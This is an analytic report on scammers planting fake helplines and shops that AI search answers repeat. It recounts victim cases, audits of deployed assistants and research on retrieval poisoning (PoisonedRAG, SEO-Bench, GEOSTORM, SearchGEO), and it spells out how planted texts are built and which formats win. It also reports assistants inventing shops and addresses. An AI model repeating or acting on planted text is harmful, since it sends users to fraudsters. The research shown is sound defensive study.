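Alex Rivlin, the Las Vegas estate broker who got a fake cruise helpline from an AI Overview, is the best-documented victim. In the summer of 2025 he needed a shuttle to his Royal Caribbean ship. He didn't find a phone number in the company's app, although Royal Caribbean says it is there. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* reports that he then searched Google for "royal caribbean customer service phone number 24 hours usa".

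The person who answered Rivlin's call knew the shuttle's price and pickup points in Venice. When Rivlin questioned some fees and gratuities, the fake representative gave convincing explanations and offered to waive the shuttle fee. Rivlin agreed to pay $768 and gave his card details. The unfamiliar company name on the charge had already made him suspicious, and when two bogus charges appeared the next day, he cancelled the card. The Washington Post reports that the charges were reversed.

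This case is stronger than the others because the Post's reporter and Mike Blumenthal, a local-search specialist who had criticised Google's study of fake Maps listings, checked the number. They found Google and ChatGPT giving it for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. Rivlin's account is still the evidence that an AI Overview gave it to him, but the number was evidently circulating in AI answers. Blumenthal said that using decades-old techniques to manipulate these systems was like "shooting sitting ducks".

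A Google spokesman told the Post that AI Overviews and search results work well for common searches and that the company was working on "rarer queries like these". Rivlin's query does look rare. A company has little reason to put the words "24 hours usa" on its genuine contact page, but a scammer can easily add them to a page. Srinivasan and colleagues saw the same pattern with less popular support phrases.

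The Indian cases concern Swiggy, a food delivery company that offers help by chat and has no helpline. Chakravarti (2024), in *Elderly man tries to call Swiggy call center, loses Rs 3 Lakh*, describes a 65-year-old man whose breakfast order never arrived. He searched Google for "Swiggy call center", called the first number he saw, and lost 35,000 rupees through UPI, India's instant payment system.

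He still believed he had reached Swiggy, so he called again to get the money back. According to NDTV, a different person answered and said a colleague had taken the earlier call. Meanwhile, the scammers gained remote control of his phone and took another 250,000 to 300,000 rupees through his credit card, far more than he had lost in the first call. His son, the influencer Nikhil Chawla, made the case public.

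Android Central relays a Reddit post about a later case, in which a person searched for a Swiggy customer care number after an order from Instamart, Swiggy's grocery service, went missing. The supposed agent asked the caller to share their screen and accept a UPI request. The word "request" is misleading, because accepting one sends money out of the account. The call ended, and the post mentions no loss.

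Marcia Hannon and five other travellers, all in their 70s and 80s, were booked to fly from Boston to Geneva with Swiss International Air Lines. Swiss changed a flight, leaving them too little time to connect in Zurich. Hannon rang the number on the tickets and found it disconnected. She then joined the chat queue on the airline's website, where 47 people were ahead of her, and after more than an hour her place hadn't moved. She searched Google, called the number it displayed, and reached someone at once.

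The man promised to change the tickets and refund the old ones. He emailed Hannon a credit card authorization form with the Swiss logo, which she signed and returned. Moments later, American Express notified her of a $4,500 charge from a digital marketplace called WHOP. She hung up and reported it. Couch-Friedman writes that American Express had already flagged the payment and did not approve it. If it had gone through, the signed form might have made the charge hard to dispute. Couch-Friedman, who regularly handles such complaints, says banks are becoming less willing to give refunds.

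The usual advice is to get a company's number from its own website or app. That is still good advice, but it won't help much if the app hides the number or the line is dead. Rivlin and Hannon had both tried the company's channels first. Companies that make themselves hard to reach leave customers to search for a number elsewhere.

An immediate answer can be a sign that a helpline is fake. Woodard's Reddit user hung up on the fake United line because a human answered immediately, with no menu or queue. Hannon had the same experience but kept talking, which is understandable after an hour of waiting.

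Some fake helplines overcharge callers rather than openly stealing from them. Globes describes call centres that offer to help with the caller's task and charge far more than the official price. A Reddit user quoted by Android Authority searched for how to correct a misspelled name on a Southwest Airlines ticket and got a scam number from an AI Overview. The user warned that the scammers try to charge hundreds of dollars for the change. Someone who pays and gets a corrected ticket may never find out that the helpline was fake, so cases like this are probably missing from most fraud reports.

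### How much of this involves an AI answer?

Several of these cases appear in articles about AI search, but it isn't clear that AI supplied the numbers. Tech Edition's *Google’s AI results show fake support numbers, raising scam concerns* (2025) includes the case of Chawla's father and puts his loss at more than US$3,000. The 2024 reports of that case describe an ordinary Google search and the first number on the page, and they don't mention AI. Similarly, Couch-Friedman writes that AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, are presenting scam numbers as official ones, but in Hannon's case she writes only that Google "displayed" the number.

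Of the individual cases here, these two involve the largest sums. Where victims do blame an AI answer, the outcomes are milder: Rivlin's charges were reversed, the United caller hung up, and the Instamart caller reported no loss. PayPal also refunded Dave Gaudreau, whom Meta's chatbot misled. There are too few cases to conclude that AI answers lead to smaller losses, and people who lose a lot may stay quiet. But the bigger figures in news coverage should not be used as evidence of what AI answers cost people.

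The cases are also fewer than they appear. The Post, Android Central, Android Authority, Tech Edition, Frank on Fraud and Jacobs's article all describe Rivlin's experience, so a reader who finds all six might mistake it for several cases. Public warnings can also repeat earlier reports. University of Yamanashi's *偽サポート電話番号に注意!* ("Beware of fake support phone numbers!", 2026), a one-page Japanese notice, uses the example of a traveller hurrying to cancel a flight and warns that AI answers may contain planted numbers. It describes the scam as something found overseas. The warning is sensible, but it cites only Aurascape, so it doesn't provide a second piece of evidence.

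Some wrong numbers have nothing to do with scammers. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* describes a man who kept getting voicemails about erratic drivers. His wife, Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, found that Google's AI was apparently giving his number as a police line in Salem. The number was nowhere else online, so she thinks the AI made it up. A Reddit user cited by Android Authority complained that an AI Overview was sending another company's customers to one of his clients.

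Tech Edition found that Google's AI Mode listed three phone numbers as contact options for Swiggy, after correctly explaining that the company handles problems mainly in its app. One number belonged to Swiggy's service for signing up business partners. The other two appeared in no official directory, and a misled customer had complained about one of them on a consumer website. Swiggy states on its own site that it has no customer care phone lines, so the correct information was available and this wasn't a data void.

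### Why nobody can give a rate

The investigations show that scammers plant fake phone numbers for search and answer engines to find, and that well-known AI systems have repeated some of them. Rivlin's case and the Post's checks support this without relying on a security company. The investigations don't show how often it happens, because ZeroFox, Cyjax, Aurascape and the press accounts of Dark Sourcery don't report how many questions were asked or what share produced a fake number. None of these accounts gives a total for victims or money lost. Moneywise reports that frauds linked to search results and advertisements continue, but that category is much wider than AI answers.

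Google told WIRED, in a statement that Moneywise quotes, that its anti-spam protections are "highly effective" at keeping scams out of AI Overviews. Like the warnings about these scams, this claim comes without a rate, so it is hard to check.

The companies raising the alarm have something to sell, and ZeroFox's blog post about its findings is more alarming than the July alert that reported them. ZeroFox's analysts rated the alert's criticality as "low". In the blog post, *SEO Poisoning*, Bullock calls the situation "a trust crisis unfolding in real time" and ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. The post also adds ChatGPT to the headline, although the alert's only example comes from Google, and it describes scammers as effectively "training" language models, which the alert contains no evidence of. The PDFs are real, but the company's commercial motive is a good reason to prefer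 the analysts' account to the blog post's.

Globes claims that 92% of users accept AI answers without verifying them, but it cites only unnamed "studies," so the figure isn't much use.

The other difficulty is that an answer engine may respond differently each time. OpenAI closed the Dark Sourcery report because the researchers' results were not reproducible, but neither that nor Gizmodo's failed attempt is strong evidence that the problem is small. Suppose a fake number appears in 5% of answers to some question, and each attempt is independent. The chance of missing it in ten attempts is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A tester would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At that rate, if 10,000 of an airline's customers asked the question, about 500 would receive the scammer's number.

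Screenshots can make wrong answers look more common than they are. If researchers try many brands and phrasings and publish the worst answers, every example can be genuine even if the overall rate of wrong answers is tiny. A better test would fix the questions in advance, ask each one many times, and publish the correct answers along with the wrong ones. It could start with Dark Sourcery's list of 374 brands.

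## Audits of deployed assistants

None of the helpline investigations gives a rate, but several other groups have put many questions to live AI products and counted the bad answers. These groups define a bad answer very differently, and most of them sell services to the brands involved. Which?, a consumer organisation without that commercial interest, put 40 questions to each of six tools for *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, but the questions were about money, health, travel and consumer rights in general, not scams.

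### Fake shops in shopping answers

In September 2026 Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset, and collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that the questions included what the top websites for buying a brand were, whether the brand shipped internationally and what its regional websites were.

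Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. Podqi counted three kinds of site as risky: shops impersonating a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). An abandoned domain isn't a scam, but a scammer could buy it later and benefit from the recommendation. Neither article gives a breakdown by kind, but the share of answers with a working fake shop is probably lower than 9%, because that figure covers all three.

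The 9% also includes answers that named a risky site to warn about it. Among answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment, and 9% advised the shopper to avoid it. So about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site, which is closer to how most people would read the headline. ChatGPT warned shoppers in 24% of its risky answers. If each service supplied a third of the answers, the other two did so only a few percent of the time.

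Questions about regional sites and international shipping drew risky sites most often, in 16% of answers. Many brands have no separate shop for a given country, which often leaves a data void. The assistants sometimes filled it themselves by inventing regional shops. In one answer, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official Stüssy store and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Risky links appeared about half as often in answers about well-known brands.

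The overall rate fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second. Neither article explains why. Because the rate changed that much within a month, any single figure may quickly go out of date. Google and OpenAI responded that they were still improving accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its results in independent tests and conceded that no service is perfectly accurate.

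Podqi sells a remedy for the problem it measured, and it chose the brands and wrote the questions in advance. Because the questions did not come from real shoppers, 9% is not the risk on a typical shopping question. The study also did not measure how many people clicked on these links or lost money.

According to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026), the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported in June 2026 that ChatGPT's shopping results had included links to cloned websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. The cloned sites offered discounts of up to 80%, took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details. Some of their web addresses added a word such as "official" to the brand's name.

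Russell & Bromley went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, in January 2026, and the retailer Next absorbed it. People still search for the brand, but it no longer has an official website, so scammers have an unusually clear data void to fill. A missing website doesn't explain the Dunelm case, because Dunelm is still trading and has its own site.

Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that the model behind ChatGPT may have been "poisoned". If the scammers put up the Russell & Bromley clones after the company collapsed, ChatGPT seems more likely to have found them in a search than to have learned about them in training. The finding is good evidence that cloned shops can get into ChatGPT's answers, but TechSpot doesn't report how many questions Ask Silver tried, so we can't tell how often this happens.

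Norton's Gen Threat Labs reported a 54% increase in malicious content served to chatbots, according to *AI chatbots might direct you to ghost store scams* (Stark, 2026). Stark gives no starting level, so the increase could be from almost nothing. Stark could not reproduce Norton's example of a fake shop in a chatbot's answer, but a local version of the same query produced at least one shop that the chatbot had made up. Stark's repeated tests also found at least one apparent ghost store, a fake online shop set up to take victims' money, whose page may have been planted.

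### Wrong phone numbers

Seer Interactive started its phone number study after a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had given out a scam number for Chase Bank. The agency put 178 questions, such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?", to seven AI search products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Meta's assistant, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. The answers included a phone number 91% of the time. Seer then checked the numbers in three ways:

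- 27% matched the company's Google Business Profile, its listing on Google.
- 64% appeared on one of the company's customer service pages.
- 93% appeared on the page that the AI product cited.

The headline claim that AI gets phone numbers wrong 36% of the time comes from the second check, which a genuine number can fail. For example, Seer found several different numbers for IHG Hotels and acknowledges that all of them may reach the company.

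The 93% figure suggests that the products rarely made up a phone number when they cited a page. If the second and third checks cover the same answers, at least 29% of the numbers appeared on the cited page but not on the company's own service pages. Some of these were probably out of date or belonged to another department, and some may have been planted. Seer doesn't report how many belonged to scammers, so 36% can't be taken as the rate of scam numbers.

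Scammers can plant false information on third-party sites, which made up 59% of the products' citations. The most common was GetHuman, a directory of customer service contacts. For video game companies, the products relied heavily on the complaints site Pissed Consumer and the Better Business Bureau.

Seer's scores for individual products don't fit its overall results. It gives Gemini the highest accuracy, at 89%, and ChatGPT the lowest, at 68%. An overall average has to fall between the best and worst scores, but 27%, 64% and 93% are all outside that range. The product scores must therefore be based on another standard or a different set of answers, and combining them with the 36% headline figure would be a mistake.

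A later study, Seer Interactive's *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time*, shows how much accuracy figures can depend on whether unanswered prompts are counted. The agency tested 1,562 prompts about itself. On average, 66% of the responses were accurate, 2.8% were inaccurate, and 31.2% gave no answer. Claude had the lowest overall accuracy, at 52.6%, but was right 98% of the time when it answered. Someone could truthfully report that AI failed on about a third of the prompts or that it was wrong on fewer than 3%, but for a person trying to avoid a scam, no answer is much better than a wrong one.

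### Login pages that don't exist

In July 2025, Netcraft, a security company that finds and takes down scam websites, published *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*. Its researchers asked models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands' websites, using simple requests, including one from a user who had lost a bookmark. Over several rounds, the models gave 131 different hostnames, or specific site addresses, on 97 domains.

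Of the 97 domains, 64 belonged to the right brand and 5 to unrelated but legitimate businesses. The other 28 were unregistered, parked (registered but unused) or without active content. The headline figure of 34% refers to the 33 domains that the brands did not own. None of the 33 was an active phishing site (a fake page that steals passwords).

An unregistered domain cannot host a planted page, so the model must have invented the address or reproduced one that had lapsed. Netcraft attributes the errors to hallucination, which it thinks is more likely for smaller brands because they appear less often in training data. Gal Moyal of Noma Security told Information Security Buzz that criminals can register the addresses a model generates and put phishing pages there. Such a scam would not require anyone to poison the search results.

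Netcraft's conclusion that more than one in three users could be sent to the wrong site doesn't follow from its figures, because the researchers counted distinct domains, not answers. If a model answered 100 requests, giving the correct domain 90 times and a different wrong one each of the other ten times, ten of its 11 distinct domains (91%) would be wrong, but only 10% of its answers would be. Netcraft doesn't report how often each domain came up.

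The report also describes a case that did involve a planted page. Someone asked Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login address, and the first link was a fake bank page on Google Sites, Google's free website builder. The real site appeared further down. Netcraft blames AI rather than SEO and says the recommendation bypassed signals such as domain reputation, but it offers no evidence for this. The page was on a Google domain, whose reputation may well have helped it.

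Assistants also make many ordinary mistakes about shopping. Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 shopping questions, five times each. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that 86% of the questions produced a repeatable factual conflict, for instance over a price or specification. Such errors can occur without a scammer, so a count of all wrong answers is a poor measure of retrieval poisoning.

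### A test with known spam sites

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) reached a much more reassuring result in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*. The researchers, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that answer engines stopped over 99.78% of traditional black-hat SEO attacks. They called their test set SEO-Bench.

To build it, the researchers searched Google for 11,800 terms and saved the top 50 results for each. Some terms concerned illegal goods or services, and the rest were trending searches. Software then picked out pages that used black-hat techniques, and the researchers kept 1,000 pairs of a search term and a spam site, 200 for each of five techniques. The first three techniques are keyword stuffing, cloaking and link farms (the linking networks described earlier). The fourth, redirection, exploits a flaw in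 a reputable site to send its visitors elsewhere. The fifth, semantic confusion, hides an illicit promotion inside copied legitimate text.

Chen and colleagues surveyed ten products and tested nine of them: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Komo and five open-source systems. They left out Google AI Overviews, the most widely seen answer engine, because its availability was limited and unstable. They used models that are now old, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, and ran every search term three times on each product, for 27,000 requests in all.

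An attack succeeded if the spam site's link appeared among the answer's final references. The answer did not have to repeat anything from the site. The researchers measured how many attacks each engine stopped at three stages:

1. **Understanding.** The engine ran no search at all in 15.7% of cases.
2. **Retrieval.** When it did search, the spam site was missing from the results 98.2% of the time.
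3. **Summarizing.** When the site was in the results, the engine left it out of the final references 85.2% of the time.

The share that got through all three is therefore:

0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148 ≈ 0.0022, or 0.22%

The 99.78% comes from multiplying averages in this way, not from counting failed attacks. The researchers could not see what ChatGPT and Gemini retrieved, and the published retrieval average of 98.2% can be reproduced only by counting both products as having blocked everything at that stage. Without them, the average is 97.7%.

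Multiplying each product's own rates shows that Perplexity cited about 0.6% of the spam sites, Komo 1.6%, Gemini 0.2% and ChatGPT none. The average over all nine products, about 0.28%, is close to the headline figure, but Komo's rate is roughly seven times the headline figure. Semantic confusion was the most successful technique, and Komo cited about 4.5% of the sites that used it.

The researchers checked 100 pages that their software had labelled as semantic confusion and found that 23 were false alarms. Unless they removed such pages from the test set, some of the successful "attacks" may have been ordinary pages that were reasonable to cite.

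### Why fake helplines may do better than ordinary spam

The test probably exaggerates how well the engines' defences work. Chen and colleagues chose sites that already ranked in Google's top 50 for a particular search. An engine that reads only the first ten results would miss a site in 40th place even if the engine had no defence against spam. Other engines use different indexes, so many of the sites would be missing from their results anyway.

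The search terms also limited ChatGPT's exposure to planted information, because it ran no search for 75.8% of them. It refused about three in ten of those on safety grounds and treated the rest as statements rather than queries, a misunderstanding that a bare trending phrase can easily cause. A request for an airline's phone number is clear and harmless, so ChatGPT is unlikely to refuse it or mistake it for a statement.

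Query rewriting also disrupted the spam. When the researchers entered the rewritten queries into Google, 98.16% did not return the original spam site, and even small changes in wording had a large effect. The researchers don't report rerunning the original queries at the same time, so some sites may have dropped out of Google. The helpline scammers prepare for rewriting by covering many versions of the same question.

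At the last stage, the engines tended to leave out pages that were illicit or didn't match the question, but a fake support page looks harmless and matches the question closely.

Most of the engines also favoured popular domains, and the share of authoritative links was nearly 50% higher in ChatGPT than in Google. This should keep out a scammer's new website, but Chen and colleagues warn that it may increase the danger from compromised reputable sites and from comments posted on them. Over 60% of the links from Khoj and Perplexica, two of the open-source engines, were unreliable because the engines had invented the web addresses.

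### Pages designed for language models

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested seven tactics aimed at answer engines. One was to match the engine's rewritten queries, and another was to keep closely to the topic. The other five changed the presentation, with shorter passages, more headings, more images, more internal links or a question-and-answer format. The researchers built 450 blogs on a domain they controlled, each promoting a different brand of the same type of product. Fifty blogs used each tactic, 50 were plain and 50 used semantic confusion. They then asked each engine ten times to recommend a product using only that domain.

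Short passages did best on most of the engines, followed by text that anticipated rewritten queries. On Perplexity, blogs with short passages made up 28% of the test sites retrieved, blogs that anticipated rewritten queries 20%, and plain blogs 7%. If the tactics had made no difference, each of the nine groups would have made up about 11%.

These figures are shares of the successes, so they add up to 100% however rare success is. The 28% for pages with short passages is therefore not their chance of getting into an answer. The engines also chose only among test sites, with no genuine shops competing. The experiment shows which planted pages beat other planted pages, and its figures cannot be compared with the 0.22% from the first test.

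Some of the numbers are also very small. In Perplexity's final references, every group's share is a multiple of one-eighth, so the total may have been only eight citations. The ChatGPT and Gemini models refused to open any of the test sites, so the experiment provides no evidence about those two.

The question-and-answer format, which helpline scammers favour, did better than plain text at retrieval on only three of seven engines. This is weak evidence against the format, because the researchers asked for a product recommendation, while a scammer can title a page with the exact question a traveller will ask.

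### How the results fit together

| Audit | Headline | Percentage of what | Source of the errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Podqi, as reported by Antipov | 4% to 15% | Answers to shopping questions | Fake or counterfeit shops, abandoned domains, some inventions |
| Seer Interactive | 36% | Phone numbers given | Mostly third-party pages; scam share unknown |
| Netcraft | 34% | Distinct domains suggested | Invention or stale data |
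| Chen and colleagues | 0.22% | Pairs of a search term and a known spam site | Planted or manipulated pages |

Podqi checked whether the answer to each question included any risky site, while Chen and colleagues checked whether a particular spam site appeared. An engine can reject nearly every bad page and still give a fair number of bad answers, because many bad pages may be candidates for each answer. The question types also differ. Podqi asked about regional shops and included small brands, where genuine information tends to be scarce, while SEO-Bench used illicit terms and trending searches.

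*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) tested nine models in 6,156 shopping runs. The 37% is the share of runs in which a model bought an obviously fake deal, not the share of answers containing one.

Some simple arithmetic shows how a low rate per page can become a high rate per question. Suppose a scammer plants n pages aimed at the same question, and each independently has a 0.22% chance of getting into the answer. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

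P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.0022)ⁿ

With 100 pages the chance is about 20%, and with 1,000 it is about 89%. It reaches 9%, Podqi's overall rate, with only 43 pages. The two results are therefore compatible, but this doesn't show that each question in Podqi's study involved 43 pages.

The 20% and 89% figures are probably too high for ordinary bulk spam. In practice the pages would not be independent. Scammers copy the same template, phone number and host, so a filter that catches one page will often catch the rest. At the extreme, 1,000 identical pages might do no better than one, leaving the chance at 0.22%. The pages also compete for limited places in the search results. And the spam sites in SEO-Bench had already reached Google's top 50, which most newly planted pages never do.

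Scammers can ask the answer engine the question themselves, see which page it cites and make more pages like it, so the chance per page may rise above 0.22%.

Successes are also likely to cluster by brand. A planted page that ranks well for one brand may reach many of the people who ask about that brand until someone removes it. Answers do vary, though. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) describes a test by the marketing agency Fractl in which about half of the suggested brands changed when researchers repeated a question. An audit's average can easily hide clustering. In a study of 151 brands with equal numbers of questions, a brand whose customers got a fake shop every time would add less than one percentage point to the overall rate.

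## Controlled experiments with planted false claims

Controlled experiments can show whether planted text caused an engine's bad answers, while audits can often only count them. Researchers write the false text themselves, add it to the pages a system retrieves, and compare the answers with those from a run without it. If they invent a restaurant and the answer recommends it, the planted text is almost certainly the reason. These experiments are less realistic than actual attacks because researchers have good reasons not to publish falsehoods on the live web.

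### Three experiments from 2024

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem as tampering with a database. The attacker can add a few texts to the database but cannot read it or query the language model. The attacker picks a question, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and a wrong answer, such as "Tim Cook".

Each planted text has to meet two conditions. The retriever must select it for the question, and the model must give the wrong answer when it reads that text alone. These can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question would match it perfectly and mislead nobody. Zou and colleagues therefore joined two pieces:

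P = S ⊕ I

Here, I contains the false answer, S makes the whole text P resemble the question, and ⊕ joins S and I end to end. Helpline scammers use much the same structure in their question-and-answer pages.

The researchers added five such texts per question to a database of 2,681,468 genuine ones. The system then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from one standard test set. Once the retriever has picked the planted texts, they compete only with the few others it picked, so the attack was easier than the size of the database suggests. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that such attacks work only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. (The paper proposes a rival attack, and stressing this weakness helps justify it.) A bank's real phone number may appear on many pages, which would make it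 hard for planted texts to outnumber the correct ones.

PoisonedRAG also takes for granted that the attacker's text gets into the database, a step that a scammer on the open web cannot skip.

When retrieved pages disagree, the model has to choose between them. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web passages on both sides of contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage from each side, in both orders, and recorded its answer. A passage's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer that passage supported.

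Relevance to the question affected the win rate far more than style did. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, while scientific references and a confident tone made little difference or lowered it slightly. This is some evidence that helpline pages worded to match a question have an advantage after retrieval as well as during it.

This evidence is limited because the models, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are now old. Wan and colleagues also left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models could not favor reputable sites. When the researchers asked models to rate how convincing each passage was on its own, the ratings had little connection with the models' choices, so asking a model which sources it trusts may not reveal much.

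Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested two publicly available products, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They put 50 product pages on their own website, including some for invented cameras. The pages would never have ranked in an ordinary search, so the researchers told the engines to search that site. When an invented camera competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Bing recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time before the attack and 59.4% after it. It recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time.

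Most of these attacks used hidden instructions to the model, so they are better evidence about prompt injection than about false facts. But some pages worked with only a greeting to the model and praise for the product.

Nestaas and colleagues also let several sellers attack at once. Each seller did better by attacking than by not attacking, but together they got fewer recommendations than if nobody had attacked. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks. Rival scammers who target the same airline might spoil each other's results.

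### One forum comment, many questions

These experiments mostly did not test whether a planted page would be retrieved. Zhang and colleagues' May 2026 study of Reddit comments and other user-generated content, discussed earlier, measured that step too. It looked at deep-research agents, which run many searches and combine the results into a long report. The agents kept fetching the same few pages, so the extra searches diluted a bad page with good ones less than might be expected.

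The researchers used 176 questions on 11 topics, from brunch in Detroit to cancelling Comcast's Xfinity internet service. They ran them through three open-source agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink. UGC made up between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents fetched, and more than half of it came from Reddit. For each page, the researchers calculated a recurrence score:

recurrence = questions on a topic for which the agent fetched the page ÷ all questions on that topic

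OmniThink fetched the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a Dyson (a recurrence of 1). For at least ten of the 11 topics, each agent had at least one recurring page of user-generated content. The agents all got their results from Google, and a popular thread about cancelling Xfinity is relevant however the customer words the question. Query rewriting kept out most of the spam sites in SEO-Bench, but it protects much less against a comment planted on a page that many different queries return.

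Zhang and colleagues tested the attack without posting anything online. Their software, GEOSTORM, sat between the agent and the search service. If a search returned the target page, GEOSTORM added the planted text to the agent's copy. Otherwise it changed nothing, so the researchers could not force the agent to see the planted text.

For each topic, a language model wrote a passage promoting an invented business, adapted it to most of the topic's questions, and cut it to about 13 words. One sentence recommended a restaurant called Sol Azteca to people who wanted Mexican food near Austin. GEOSTORM attached it to the search snippet of a Reddit thread. Co-STORM's report then described Sol Azteca as "highly recommended" and cited the thread.

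With one altered page per topic, the results were:

| Agent | Exposure rate | Adoption rate | Share of all reports naming the invented business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's tables show that the adoption rate was 38% to 51%, though its abstract describes this range as the share of reports that cited the planted text. Citation was more common. Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it was exposed to it, but named the business only about half the time.

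Even the last column is probably a little high. STORM's percentages all fit a total of 143 questions, which is the full 176 minus the 33 about supplements for muscle or weight loss. STORM never fetched an altered page on those two topics. If the researchers left out those 33 questions, including them would lower STORM's overall rate from 37.1% to about 30%.

The choice of target pages also favoured the attack. Zhang and colleagues picked them from records of the agents' own searches, while a real attacker would have to guess by searching Google. The experiment also had no moderators to delete the comment and no wait for Google to index it. However, the position of the planted text worked against the attack, because it always went at the end, where a length limit is most likely to cut it off.

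Altering three pages per topic raised the share of reports that included the invented business to 40.9% for Co-STORM, 45.8% for STORM and 32.8% for OmniThink. Altering every page the agent fetched from a subreddit, one of Reddit's topic forums, had mixed results. OmniThink's exposure rose to 86.4%, but its adoption rate fell to 23.1%, so the invented business appeared in only 20.0% of its reports, down from 32.8% with three altered pages.

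All three agents used the same language model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them come from the surrounding software. OmniThink compares pieces of text with each section of its report and keeps only the three closest matches, which removed some of the planted text. Co-STORM instead puts every snippet it retrieves into its notes.

### Longer texts, full threads and resistant topics

Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the planted text on the Xfinity topic, where they promoted an invented cancellation service called CancelEase. At about eight words, Co-STORM's adoption rate was 15.4% and STORM's was 42.9%. At about 21 words, those rates rose to 100% and 88.9%. OmniThink's rate stayed between 25% and 50%, with no clear pattern.

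The researchers think eight words gave the model too little material for a recommendation. This may not apply to a phone number, because a company's name and ten digits can be a complete answer.

The samples were also small. Co-STORM's adoption rate on this topic at about 13 words was 72.2% in the length test but 41.2% in the main test. Such a large gap is a good reason not to read much into the results for any single topic.

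The researchers also tested full Reddit threads instead of snippets. They added about 130 words to the end of threads with a median length of about 1,000 words, and altered three pages per topic. The planted text made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. The adoption rate was 52.5% for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink.

Zhang and colleagues compare these figures with the test that altered one snippet and find only a modest drop. The test that altered three snippets is a fairer baseline, and adoption was about 9 to 12 percentage points lower than in that test for each agent, even though the planted text was ten times as long. The surrounding comments evidently reduced adoption of the claim but came nowhere near eliminating it.

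In one of these runs, OmniThink listed Sol Azteca first among Austin restaurants. The citations beside its praise for Sol Azteca led to the websites of two real competitors, Suerte and Matt's El Rancho. As with cloaking, a reader who followed the citations might blame the agent for making the restaurant up.

On some topics, the planted text had little effect because the agents rarely encountered it. Hardly any UGC pages recurred for the questions about weight-loss supplements, which the researchers attribute to health authorities and similar sources filling the results. On other topics, the agents read the text but mostly ignored it. The adoption rate for an invented cryptocurrency was 30% on Co-STORM and zero on STORM, compared with 66.7% on Co-STORM and 100% on STORM for an invented roadside assistance company. Zhang and colleagues suggest that another towing firm fits naturally into a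 discussion of alternatives, while an unknown coin makes the model more sceptical.

Adoption was also low, at 14.3% and 18.2%, when the user asked whether a Roomba or a Dyson was better, which left little room for a third product. A request for a particular bank's phone number is even narrower.

Zhang and colleagues ran another test after moderators of supplement forums reported real attempts at manipulation. They adapted 460 questions from Reddit posts about compounds that have little good evidence, and planted a short testimonial for a compound that doesn't exist. The testimonial reached Co-STORM in 21.5% of runs, and the fake compound appeared in 46.5% of the reports from those runs, or 10% of all reports.

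In one example, according to the clean report, 19% of users had found a drug less effective. According to the poisoned version, some of those users had switched to the invented compound and got better results. The agent had combined a planted anecdote with a statistic from its other material, producing a sentence more persuasive than anything the researchers had written.

Like the other tests, this one counted any report that contained the invented name. It did not measure how strongly the report recommended the compound.

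### Several fake sources that agree

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, kept the software the same and changed the language model, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues did. In a test called SearchGEO, they asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every question once with clean search results and once under each of six kinds of attack, for 308 cases per model. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended the attacker's product or service.

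The success rates across the 264 attacked cases ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. These are close to adoption rates because SearchGEO replaced the top search result, or the top three, with planted pages.

No attack succeeded against Claude in 264 cases, which is impressive but doesn't prove that the model is immune. If the true success rate were 0.5% and the cases were independent, this result would still occur about a quarter of the time.

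The kind of attack mattered as much as the model:

| What the researchers planted | Average success, 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false facts | 2.4% | 18.2% |
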